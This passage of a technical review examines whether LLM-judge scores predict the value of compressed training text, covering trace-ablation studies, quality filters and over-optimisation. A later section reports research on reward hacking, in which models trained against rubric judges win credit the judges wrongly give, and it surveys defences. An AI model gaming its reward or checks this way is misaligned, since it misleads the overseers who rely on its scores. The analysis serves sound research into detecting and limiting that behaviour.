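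A stated goal or past practice can also determine which information counts as important. *GACC-Bench* (2026) states a goal in its compression prompt and asks for the information most useful for it. *OmitEHR* (2026) learns which sentences matter from summaries that clinicians wrote before language models were common. In a review of 25 hospital admissions, it found an average of 5.6 meaningful omissions per summary, compared with 3.3 for a pipeline of language models. An omission counted as meaningful if at least one of two clinicians confirmed it.

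Training text has no single purpose and usually no such archive, so a developer would need a written rubric. For logical content, the rubric could define a relation as critical if losing it changes what the text permits or whether its conclusion follows. By that standard, the condition and exception in the pump rule are critical. Whether the cause is critical is debatable, because an operator can follow the rule without knowing it, but a model learning about pumps might benefit more from the cause than from the exact limit.

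A developer can also decide what a text must contain before compressing it. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) tested assistants that had stored a user's preference for short answers, and found that they often left out information that could change the user's decision. Gemini's answers lacked such information 68% of the time. A one-line instruction not to omit it reduced this to 58%, and having the model first decide what had to be said reduced it to 44%. For DeepSeek, the figures were 47%, 31% and 19%. A compressor and a checker could share one list of what must be said, but both would then miss anything the list left out.

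## Whether judge scores predict what a trained model learns

A checklist can show that a text has lost an exception to a rule, but a developer making training data also needs to know whether the loss makes the trained model worse. A judge's score is useful for this only if losing logical content does harm the model and the judge gives lower scores to texts that have lost it. These conditions are separate, because a judge could overlook a missing step that has no effect on the trained model, or give a high score to a text that teaches a rule wrongly.

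Most of the evidence on the first question comes from reasoning traces, the step-by-step working that a model writes before its final answer. Developers fine-tune weaker models on traces from stronger ones. Traces suit experiments because researchers can delete or scramble the steps and test the trained model on problems with known answers.

### Deleted, shuffled and replaced steps

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 4,618 correct mathematics solutions written by another model, QwQ-32B-Preview. They then repeated the training with altered reasoning traces, but left the explanation at the end of each solution unchanged. The model's average score on four mathematics benchmarks was 56.7 before training and 66.3 after training on the unaltered traces.

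Most changes to the content of the traces did surprisingly little harm. Training on traces that reached a wrong answer still gave an average score of 63.1. Replacing 70% of the digits with random ones, which can produce steps such as "1+1=3", gave 62.0, but replacing all of them gave 2.7. Removing every reasoning keyword the researchers looked for, such as "wait" and "but", gave 63.0.

Changes to whole steps did more damage:

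| Share of steps changed | Deleted | Shuffled | Replaced with steps from other problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 62.3 | 62.3 | 63.7 |
| 67% | 53.5 | 57.2 | 52.0 |
| 100% | 49.5 | 56.1 | 44.5 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the structure of a trace matters much more than the content of its individual steps.

The "deleted" column is the closest to compression, but its first figure is weak evidence. The whole four-point fall comes from AIME, where the model solved five fewer of the 30 problems. Chance alone might move the average that far, since removing 20% of the keywords seemed to do more harm than removing 50% (62.3 against 65.9). The falls at 67% and 100% are larger and appear on all four benchmarks.

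Even those drops may not come from lost logic, because models trained on the shortened traces also wrote shorter answers, and long working helps with hard problems. When Li and colleagues trained the same model on short solutions from another collection, with no steps deleted, its average dropped to about 44. Replacing steps keeps the length roughly the same and still does harm, which is better evidence that a trace has to be coherent. But replacement also adds irrelevant material, so it doesn't isolate the effect of omitting steps.

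### Traces from the wrong problem

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) report a result in *Beyond Semantics* that seems to contradict this. They trained small models from scratch to find paths through mazes. The training traces were logs from A*, a standard search algorithm, so a program could check every step a model wrote.

With 500,000 training mazes, a model trained on solutions alone solved 10.0% of the test mazes, while one trained on solutions with correct logs solved 79.9%. The researchers then swapped the logs between mazes, so that each log was complete and well formed but described a search through a different maze. The model trained on swapped logs solved 83.3%, even though none of the logs it wrote before correct solutions were valid.

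The swapped logs often did even better on unfamiliar mazes:

| Mazes in training | Mazes in the test | Correct logs | Swapped logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| without loops | same kind | 79.9% | 83.3% |
| without loops | caves carved by a random walk | 0.0% | 11.7% |
| cave-like, with random walls | same kind | 56.2% | 89.1% |
| cave-like, with random walls | caves carved by a random walk | 62.1% | 95.4% |

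Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that traces help by being consistent, whether or not they are correct. In a smaller experiment with 50,000 mazes, they swapped only some of the traces. As the swapped share grew, accuracy fell at first, then recovered, and eventually matched or exceeded the accuracy with correct traces. Training on a mixture of correct and swapped traces was therefore worse than training on swapped traces alone. Compressed corpora usually contain a similar mixture of intact and damaged traces, though the damage is missing steps rather than swapped traces.

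### Cutting out the middle

Removing steps can also help. In *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training*, Hwang, Yun and colleagues (2026) removed the middle of each trace, about 20% of all tokens. They compared training on these shortened traces with training on full traces and on traces that kept only the beginning or only the end. The table gives average scores on AIME, on a general mathematics benchmark and on a set of graduate-level science questions.

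| Model and training set | Full trace | Beginning only | End only | Beginning and end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, 1,000 traces | 73.5 | 73.7 | 71.8 | 75.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, 100,000 traces | 65.8 | 62.2 | 59.9 | 67.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, 100,000 traces | 59.0 | 58.2 | 52.7 | 60.0 |

The gains from cutting the middle are between one and two points. In the first row, most of the gain comes from AIME, and truncation may be a simpler explanation for it. The researchers cut off full traces at 20,000 tokens, so some may have lost the ending that the shortened versions kept.

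Other tests support the idea that the middle of a trace matters less. When a model generated answers from traces with one part removed, its answers changed least if that part was the middle. Hwang and colleagues also had a model rewrite one part of each trace and measured how well it predicted the original answer. Perplexity was 1.54 with the original trace, 1.52 with a rewritten middle, 1.56 with a rewritten beginning and 1.58 with a rewritten end. These differences are tiny but in the same direction as the training results.

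Earlier work by Havrilla and Iyer, reported in the survey *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026), also found that performance may hold up under low or moderate noise in the training traces. *Protoreasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) randomly skips steps in its training traces to encourage the model to generalise.

### Why the results differ

The results conflict partly because the researchers removed different parts of the trace. Li and colleagues deleted steps at random, which can remove a step that later ones depend on. Hwang and colleagues cut a continuous block from the part where models tend to repeat checks, backtrack and elaborate needlessly. A compressor that could tell steps that later ones depend on from needless ones might remove a good deal without harm, but a fixed compression ratio doesn't separate them.

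Consistency within a trace could explain the rest. When Li and colleagues replaced every step, each trace became a jumble of steps from many problems, and the model ended up worse than before training. Valmeekam and colleagues gave each problem a coherent trace from a different problem. The comparison is only suggestive, because Li and colleagues fine-tuned a large model on a few thousand mathematics problems, while Valmeekam and colleagues trained small models from scratch on mazes. However, Valmeekam and colleagues also fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model and report largely consistent results, so model size and prior training may not be the main difference.

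Whether judge scores predict learning also depends on how learning is tested. All three studies mainly count correct final answers, but the maze experiments show that a model can give a correct answer after invalid steps. A developer who also wanted sound reasoning would judge the swapped logs very differently.

Hwang and colleagues suggest that a model can fill in missing steps from what it already knows. This is plausible for mathematics, but it is the main reason not to apply these results to documents such as the pump manual. A model learns a way of working from a trace and applies it to new problems, but it needs to learn the exceptions themselves from a manual. A model trained only on version A cannot learn that the emergency pump is exempt from the 2 bar limit. Experiments on traces therefore provide little evidence about how much harm a lost condition or exception does when the rule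 is new to the model.

### Compact restatements under a word budget

Experiments on ordinary prose come closer to compressed training text. BabyLM is a yearly competition to train language models on limited text. In 2026, its smallest English track allowed a corpus of 10 million words and total training on 100 million words, counting repeats. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an entry that paired passages with restatements of their content. Shortening the restatements increased the number of pairs that fit in a block of 423,520 words from 10,094 to 12,155. In the final set, the passages were about 1.6 times as long as their restatements, so the compression was mild.

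An automated research system called Qiushi Engine carried out the work, from preparing the data to analysing the results, while the human team set the goals and supplied the resources. The system caught at least one serious problem in its own work. The same data had seemed to affect two model designs very differently, but the designs had started from different weights despite sharing a random seed. Once the system copied the shared weights across, the difference became much weaker. The team has released the code and research records, but independent replication matters more than usual because one system designed, ran and interpreted the experiments.

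The restatements raised test scores in one model configuration but lowered them in another. In a configuration based on the DeBERTa design, they raised the average over five tests by 0.39 points late in training, compared with 0.34 for adding different sentences from the same sources and 0.03 for near-exact repetition. In a configuration based on RoBERTa, a related design, the restatements lowered the average by 0.69 points, even though they reduced the training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts its training text.

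The effect of compact restatements also depended on how long the model had trained. In one comparison using a different set of seven tests, the model trained with them was 0.83 points behind its reference after 20 million words but 1.35 points ahead after 80 million, so a short trial would have made the restatements look harmful.

The distance between training texts also mattered. Yang and colleagues measured how much a source helped the model predict words in its restatement that were missing from the source. When each training source and its restatement were close enough for the model to read together, this benefit grew by 0.71 and 0.82 nats in two runs. A gain of 0.7 nats roughly doubles the probability of the right word. When the same texts were too far apart to read together, the benefit grew by only 0.12 and 0.03 nats.

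The gain from new training text depended partly on the text it replaced. Adding the same block of web text improved the average score on four tests by 0.70 points when it replaced adult prose, but by only 0.08 when it replaced speech, much of it addressed to children.

In the experiment closest to testing lost logic, Qiushi Engine compared coherent text, late in training, with a version in which it had shuffled the segments of each training example. The average score across seven tests was 44.11 with coherent text and 43.12 with shuffled text. This suggests that connections between passages help a model learn, but it doesn't show the effect of deleting a condition or a cause. The restatement experiments don't show that effect either, because the training set still contained the sources, as in DatologyAI's work, and the tests mostly cover grammar, everyday knowledge and human reading behaviour.

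A restatement gets the same grade regardless of whether a DeBERTa or a RoBERTa trains on it, when in training it appears, and how close it is to the source. In these results, its training value changes with all three, so a single grade from any judge can at best predict that value in a particular setting.

### Quality scores and trained models

Judge scores can still predict training value among ordinary web pages, depending on what the judge is asked. The FineWeb-Edu filter and Ask-LLM both selected pages that trained better models, while selecting pages by QuRating's style score helped little.

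Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, examined why such selection works. They studied classifiers rather than prompted judges. Each classifier learns to tell a small, trusted collection from the general web, and its ideal score for a page x is

s(x) = p_trusted(x) / (p_trusted(x) + p_web(x)),

where the two terms are the probabilities of finding that page in the trusted collection and on the web. The developer keeps the pages with the highest scores.

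The models had 350 million parameters. As the filter became stricter, their accuracy on a set of easy science questions generally rose, but they did not consistently get better at predicting the trusted collection itself. With most collections, their loss on the trusted text fell at first and then rose. With two of them, models trained with the strictest filters predicted that text worse than a model trained on unfiltered text.

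The formula helps explain this because a page scores highly if it is likely in the trusted collection and unlikely on the web, so the filter favours the part of the collection that least resembles the web. When the researchers divided one collection into tenths by score, stricter filtering kept improving predictions of the top tenth but made predictions of the bottom tenth much worse. The top tenth was also closer to the science questions. The score therefore predicted one measure of training value much better than another.

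Nait Saada and colleagues propose a definition of quality that depends on training instead of appearance. A clean dataset counts as better than a dirty one if a model trained on the clean text predicts even the dirty text at least as well as a model trained on the dirty text:

L(θ_clean, D_dirty) ≤ L(θ_dirty, D_dirty).

Here θ is the trained model, D the text used for testing and L the loss. The researchers first tried this on datasets in which they had scrambled the tokens of some documents. Training on less scrambled data mostly improved predictions of more scrambled data, except when none of the training documents were scrambled. Datasets ranked by classifier score showed no such pattern. They suggest that the scores reflect similarity in style or subject more than quality.

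This is a reason for caution about quality scores in general, but it doesn't show whether a judge's score would reflect the loss of logical content. Classifiers of this kind compare whole pages by subject and style, while a judge with access to the source has far more information to use.

Some useful properties of training text, such as a mix of sources, belong to the whole collection, so a judge that grades one text at a time can't detect them. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (Schaffelder and Gatt, 2025) compared Llama models fine-tuned on answers written by one model with Llama models fine-tuned on answers written by several. The models trained on answers from several sources predicted human-written answers better.

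One alternative is to build a quality filter from training results. *MiniCPM4* (2025), a paper on a family of small models, hypothesises that texts which improve a trained model are also good examples for training such a filter. A filter built this way has some connection to training value, but it could still miss that a text has lost an exception if the tests used to choose the examples included no questions about exceptions.

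### Judges as the final test

An experiment that measures the effect of training data can still reveal little if a judge grades the trained models. In *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) took good answers and added biases such as needless length, irrelevant references and factual errors. They report keeping only the biased answers that GPT-4o, as judge, still scored at least 9 out of 10. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 10, 30 or 50 clean or biased answers, and had GPT-4o and a second judge, JudgeLM, grade the trained models.

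| Training answers | GPT-4o's score | JudgeLM's score |
|---|---|---|
| none | 8.06 | 8.18 |
| 50 clean | 8.86 | 8.51 |
| 50 biased | 8.46 | 8.57 |
| 1,000 general and 50 clean | 8.74 | 7.92 |
| 1,000 general and 50 biased | 8.79 | 7.99 |

Gao and colleagues conclude that models trained on biased answers consistently did worse. GPT-4o's scores support this for the small training sets, but JudgeLM rated these models higher at all three sizes. When the researchers added 1,000 general examples, both judges rated the model trained on biased answers slightly higher. It is also unclear how highly the biased answers had scored, since GPT-4o's reported average for answers with factual errors was only 4.00.

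Even if the scores had been consistent, they would mainly have shown which models write answers that judges like. If a judge doesn't notice that the training text omits an exception, it probably won't notice when the trained model's answers omit it too, so the results wouldn't show the harm. Testing the trained model on questions with fixed correct answers avoids this problem.

### The missing experiment

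None of these studies both grades one corpus at several compression levels and trains a model on each level. Such an experiment could answer both questions, and a fairly small one would be enough.

The corpus could consist of manuals, regulations and explanations about invented machines and places, so that a model can't already know the answers. Researchers would compress each passage to 2:1, 4:1 and 8:1. At each ratio they would make a fluent and a telegraphic version, each with and without the relations on an audited list of conditions, causes, exceptions and inference steps. That makes 12 compressed corpora, plus the original. Comparing versions with the same style and ratio would separate the effect of losing relations from the effects of shorter or clumsier text. At 8:1, a fluent version may have room for the relations only if it drops some facts, so the researchers would need to record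 lost facts as well as lost relations.

Several judges would grade the same passages before any training: one that doesn't see the source, one that grades against it, one with a list of presence checks, and a classifier that takes little compute to run. Using models from at least two families would show whether a blind spot comes from one model or from the method.

The researchers would then train a model on each corpus, starting from identical weights and repeating each run with several random seeds. The main runs should leave out the original passages, which could make up for information lost in compression. The researchers should also test two training budgets. If every model trains on each passage once, the model trained on the 4:1 corpus gets a quarter as many tokens as the one trained on the originals. If every model trains on the same number of tokens, the 4:1 model can cover four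 times as many passages, which is the reason to compress.

The tests should have fixed answers and separate scores for facts, conditions, causes and exceptions. For the pump manual, one question might be whether an operator may restart the main pump at 4 bar. General language tests would show whether telegraphic text had made the model worse at ordinary prose. The researchers should test each model at several points in training because of the reversal in the BabyLM results.

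Finally, they would compare the judges' scores with the test results. A single correlation across all the corpora could be misleading, as these invented results for four of them show:

| Corpus | Average judge score | Correct answers about rules |
|---|---|---|
| 2:1, relations kept | 8.0 | 70% |
| 2:1, relations lost | 8.1 | 62% |
| 8:1, relations kept | 6.0 | 50% |
| 8:1, relations lost | 6.2 | 40% |

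The correlation between judge scores and trained-model performance is 0.88, but only because both fall as compression increases. At both compression ratios, the judge gives the higher score to the corpus that trains the worse model, so a developer using these scores to choose between two compressors at the same ratio would pick the wrong one. The researchers should therefore also report correlations within each ratio.

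The experiment need not take much compute. Qiushi Engine ran its whole programme on two Nvidia H100 chips, with a corpus of 10 million words. Nait Saada and colleagues found that their training-based measure of quality changed only mildly between models of 125 million and 1.3 billion parameters, which is some reason to think small models can give useful results. DeBERTa and RoBERTa gave opposite results, which is a reason to run the experiment on more than one model design.

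## What happens when text is selected to score well

The experiment just proposed would use texts that nobody had selected for their scores. In practice, developers grade text to keep the highest-scoring examples, and some also train the compressor to raise its scores. Either step can make a judge less accurate than it looked in testing, because both steps favour texts that the judge overrates as well as good ones. Over-optimisation means raising a score until the quality it is meant to measure stops improving or gets worse.

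### Rise and fall against a fixed standard

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect in chat answers. Using human raters would have taken a huge number of ratings, so they used a "gold" model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its scores as true quality. They trained smaller "proxy" models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to imitate the gold model from pairs of answers it had labelled.

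The researchers then raised the proxy's score in two ways. In best-of-n selection, a language model writes n answers and the researchers keep the one the proxy scores highest. In reinforcement learning, the language model learns to write answers that the proxy scores highly. Either way, the gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy's score kept climbing.

To compare runs, they measured how far the answers had moved from those of the starting model, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when nothing has changed. With d as the square root of that divergence, these formulas fitted the gain in gold score:

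best-of-n: R = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·log d)

The constant a sets the early gain, and b sets how quickly that gain shrinks. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting value at d = a/b. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1).

For best-of-n, the divergence follows directly from n:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

Choosing the best of 16 samples therefore gives a KL divergence of 1.84 nats. The table shows the best-of-n curve for invented constants, a = 1 and b = 0.3.

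| Answers to choose from | KL (nats) | d | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.80 |
| 43 | 2.78 | 1.67 | 0.83 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.66 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.16 |

The researchers chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, and it still worked when they tested it up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller b, so they withstood more selection. Using a larger model to write the answers barely changed where the gold score peaked.

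Random error in the proxy can't easily explain the fall. If the proxy's score were true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, a higher score would always mean higher quality on average, though not as high as the score indicated. Gao, Schulman and Hilton mainly attribute the fall to text unlike anything the proxy was trained on. For example, longer answers may be better within the training data, and a proxy that learned this will keep rewarding length even when more length no longer helps. A judge of compressed text could make a similar mistake with short, plain sentences, which are often a virtue in web pages but can also result from a compressor dropping the conditions attached to a claim.

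The experiment can't detect faults that the proxy shares with the gold model, because it uses the gold model's scores as the standard. If neither model penalized missing exceptions, both scores could rise while exceptions disappeared from the text.

Later studies found similar limits in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the reinforcement-learning formula to methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. Correcting for length did not eliminate the over-optimisation and may have made it worse. The study used GPT-4's preferences as the standard, so it has the same weakness as the gold model.

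*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) adds the amount of preference data. If M is the number of labelled comparisons and K the KL divergence allowed, performance grows roughly in proportion to

√min(log M, K).

Once K passes log M, up to a constant, further optimisation brings no gain. Adding labels raises this limit only slowly, since doubling log M means squaring M. The formula levels off where the 2022 curves turn down, so both show gains running out, but they differ on how much harm follows.

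Filtering a corpus is also selection. Keeping a share p of the texts gives a divergence of −log p. FineWeb-Edu's filter kept about 9% of the tokens, a divergence of 2.4 nats, which is about the same as choosing the best of 29. Divergence is only a rough guide to risk, because different methods can have different effects at the same divergence.

### Choosing the best of 16 compressed versions

Suppose a developer has a model write 16 compressed versions of each passage and keeps the one the judge scores highest. Suppose also that the score and the true quality are jointly normal, with correlation r. A version that scores s standard deviations above the mean then has an expected quality r·s standard deviations above the mean. The highest of 16 scores averages about 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the expected gain in quality is about 1.77r standard deviations.

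| Correlation between score and quality | Expected change in true quality |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | +1.41 standard deviations |
| 0.2 | +0.35 |
| −0.3 | −0.53 |

The developer sees the same gain in the winning score, 1.77 standard deviations, whether the text got much better or got worse.

The relevant r is the correlation among versions of the same passage, which can be much lower than the correlation over a whole corpus. It can also be negative, since Robertson and Koyejo's source-blind judge preferred degraded text on three of ten datasets.

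Fluency alone could produce a negative correlation. If eight of the 16 versions have dropped an exception, and their smoother prose raises their scores by half a standard deviation on average, the top-scoring version will lack the exception about 72% of the time, compared with 50% for a version picked at random. This assumes the scores are otherwise independent and normally distributed.

This linear model can represent weak selection and selection in the wrong direction, but not the rise and fall that Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured. With a fixed positive r, choosing from more versions always gives a better winner. A downturn happens only if the link between score and quality weakens or reverses at high scores.

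None of these studies varied the compression ratio while selecting on a score, so whether deeper compression makes over-optimisation worse can only be inferred. It might, because losses may be harder for a judge to detect in shorter text. If r fell from 0.8 at 2:1 to 0.2 at 8:1, selection would bring a quarter of the benefit. But versions may also differ more in quality at 8:1, so choosing well would gain more, and a competent source-grounded judge might detect the larger differences more easily.

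### Judges and rubrics as rewards

In reinforcement learning on open-ended tasks, a language-model judge often supplies the reward by checking an answer against a rubric, a list of criteria. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the judge's score as a sum:

score = true quality + bias + noise.

Training can raise the score by increasing either of the first two terms. In this account, reward hacking is growth in the bias term, for example when answers become longer or more flattering because the judge gives such answers higher scores.

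Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often a judge wrongly gives credit as training goes on. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer medical and science questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the same answers but had no influence on training. Every 25 steps, the researchers counted how many of the criteria newly credited by the training judge were rejected by all three panel members.

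| Training judge | Subject | New credits rejected by the panel |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | medicine | rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | science | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | medicine | stayed between 15% and 21% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | science | stayed between 19% and 28% |

Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of the medical criteria. That figure covers all criteria, so it isn't directly comparable with a rate for new credits, but a developer who saw only that figure would have had little warning.

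The harm also showed up on HealthBench, a separate set of medical conversations with grading criteria written by physicians. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the model's score peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the stronger judge, the model's score was still rising when training ended, and it reached 0.316. Each configuration had only one training run, so the exact position of the peak could be due to chance.

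The kinds of error matter most for compressed text. Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 describe why the training judge had gone wrong in 53,447 cases, then grouped the descriptions. In 32.9% of cases, a criterion required two things and the answer contained only one. In 17.9%, the judge inferred a claim that was not in the answer. In another 16.6%, the answer contained the main claim but lacked a required reason, contrast or qualifier.

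Version A of the pump rule could easily lead a judge to make all three mistakes. If a criterion asked for both the 2 bar limit and the reason for it, a lenient judge could give full credit for the limit alone. The judge could also read version A as forbidding a restart at 4 bar. A checklist therefore offers less protection once a compressor is trained to pass it.

The stronger judge made about a seventh as many of these errors, in nearly the same proportions. This suggests that judges tend to make the same kinds of errors when checking a rubric, and that a second judge will often miss what the first one missed.

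Even accurate checking against a rubric doesn't catch faults that the rubric leaves out. For the medical model trained with GPT-OSS-120B, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric. Without the rubric, the same panel preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. On 1-to-7 scales, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

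About 90% of the rubric's weight went to things an answer should contain, and the trained model wrote longer answers with more claims, including more false ones. Mahmoud and colleagues describe the link between the rubric's weighting and these changes as a correlation, and they did not test a more balanced rubric.

A compressor with a fixed output length can't respond in quite the same way, but it might make room for listed items by cutting whatever isn't on the list.

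### Scores inside compression systems

In *ZipRL*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) train a search agent that compresses what it has read after every step. They score quality with fixed rules instead of a language-model judge, which makes the score's blind spots easy to inspect. The score weights keyword retention at 0.4, length at 0.3, readable sentences at 0.2 and a style suited to the chosen level of detail at 0.1.

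The length part gives full marks inside a target range. With l as the length of the text and a range from L to H, the rules are:

- 1 if l is between L and H;
- 0.8·l/L if the text is too short;
- 1 − 0.3(l − H)/(0.5H) if it is up to 50% too long;
- 0.3·(1.5H)/l if it is longer than that.

For a range of 1,000 to 2,000 characters, a text of 2,500 characters gets 0.85 and one of 999 gets 0.80. Falling one character short lowers the score more than running 500 over, which discourages the model from cutting too much.

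The keyword part is less protective. It ignores common words and anything under four characters, so "if", "may", "2" and "bar" don't count. With a typical list of common words, versions A and B of the pump rule each keep five of the source's keywords, so they tie even though A has lost all three relations.

Three people rated 100 of the trained model's compressed texts for fidelity and coherence. The table shows the rank correlation between each part of the score and their ratings.

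| Part of the score | Fidelity | Coherence |
|---|---|---|
| keyword retention | 0.64 | 0.29 |
| length | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| readable sentences | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| style for the level | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| whole score | 0.68 | 0.69 |

The readability part of the score is a weak indicator of fidelity. The whole score's correlation of 0.68 is fairly strong, but it covers different passages at five levels of detail, so the correlation among versions of one passage could be lower.

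Hu and colleagues also limit what the score can do. The main reward is whether the agent's final answer is correct. The quality score only moves credit between steps, by adding

0.2 × (score for this step − average score for the run).

These adjustments add up to zero over the steps of a run, so a run gains nothing by scoring highly at every step. During training, the correlation between the quality score and the task reward rose from 0.25 to 0.51, whereas over-optimisation would normally weaken it. A developer making training text can't easily copy this design, because a compressed passage has no final answer to check.

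*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* tests a method in which the small model Haiku answers a problem, asks the larger Opus yes-or-no questions, and revises its answer. In one variant, a judge scores the answer out of 10 after five questions and ends the exchange if the score is 7 or more. The test used problems that at least one of three Claude models had failed.

| Problems | Judge stopped the exchange early | Correct final answers |
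|---|---|---|
| algebra | 98.7% | 36.0% |
| basic programming | 92.5% | 17.0% |
| graduate science | 90.0% | 8.7% |
| school word problems | 89.0% | 27.6% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 50.7% | 1.3% |
| AIME competition problems | 19.6% | 11.8% |

The paper identifies two failures. On algebra, the judge's scores averaged 9.7, and it ended exchanges before Haiku had received enough help. On AIME, its scores averaged 3.0 and most exchanges ran to the end, but the judge didn't stop good answers from getting worse. Haiku had seven of 41 such problems right at the start and only one at the end.

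In the table, at most 36.0% of the algebra answers were marked correct, so at least 63% of those that the judge accepted were marked wrong. Opus scored lower on algebra overall than on the much harder AIME, so the automatic marking may have rejected some correct answers because of their form.

Across eight datasets, the share of problems solved fell from 26.6% to 22.0% with the gate. The drop can't be attributed to the gate alone, because this variant also withheld the correct answers from Opus. The gate judged solutions to problems, so a gate that judges compressed passages could behave differently.

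In the same paper, however, choosing the most compressible of up to ten solutions left Opus's accuracy within a few percentage points of a random choice, as the best-of-16 model predicts when r is near zero. The experiment measured only whether answers were correct, so the chosen solutions could still have been less clear or less complete.

### Defences

A held-out judge, which is not used for selection, can show when a score no longer reflects quality. In Mahmoud and colleagues' runs with GPT-4o-mini, the training judge's score was highest at or near the end and so gave no reason to stop, while the held-out panel's score peaked much earlier. The held-out judge should come from a different model family and, for compressed text, should have access to the source.

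Because a panel is expensive, the researchers also tried a signal that needs no outside judge. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured the probability the same model assigned to those answers without the rubric. In all four runs, this measure peaked within 100 training steps of the peak in the panel's score. It only shows how far the model has absorbed the rubric, so it can't detect a fault that the rubric leaves out.

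Limiting selection pressure can preserve most of the gain. On the best-of-n curve, stopping at half the distance to the peak gives 75% of the maximum gain. In the invented example, choosing from four versions gives nearly three-quarters of the gain from choosing among 43. QuRating also reduces selection pressure by drawing documents at random, with better odds for higher scores.

Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that this penalty worked like stopping training early and did not improve the gold score at a given distance d from that model, though they warn that this result may depend on their settings. They also predict from the formula that retraining the proxy on fresh labels k times along the way would add b·d·log k to the gold score, assuming the coefficients a and b stay the same each time.

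Using several reward models at once makes it harder to exploit the quirks of any one. *RubricArmor* (2026) lists such ensembles among the common defences, and *Rubric Dropout* (2026) cites a paper titled "Reward model ensembles mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". The evidence on juries suggests that using several judges also reduces the problem without eliminating it.

Two newer defences change the rubric. *Rubric Dropout* leaves out a random part of the criteria at each training step, so the list the model optimises against keeps changing. *RubricArmor* repairs faults in the rubric before training starts. Only *RubricArmor* could add a missing question about exceptions, because *Rubric Dropout* only removes criteria.

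Tests outside the loop measure the goal directly instead of adding another opinion of it. HealthBench was the outside test for the medical models. For compressed solutions, *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* describes a simple check in which the final answer is hidden, the model shortens the working, and then it tries to reach the answer from the short version. The paper notes that a short version might hint at the answer without preserving the reasoning.

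For a corpus of manuals or regulations, the test questions in the proposed training experiment would serve the same purpose, as long as the compressor and the judge never have access to them. A developer who repeatedly uses one such test to choose compressors is selecting on that test too, and will eventually need a new one.
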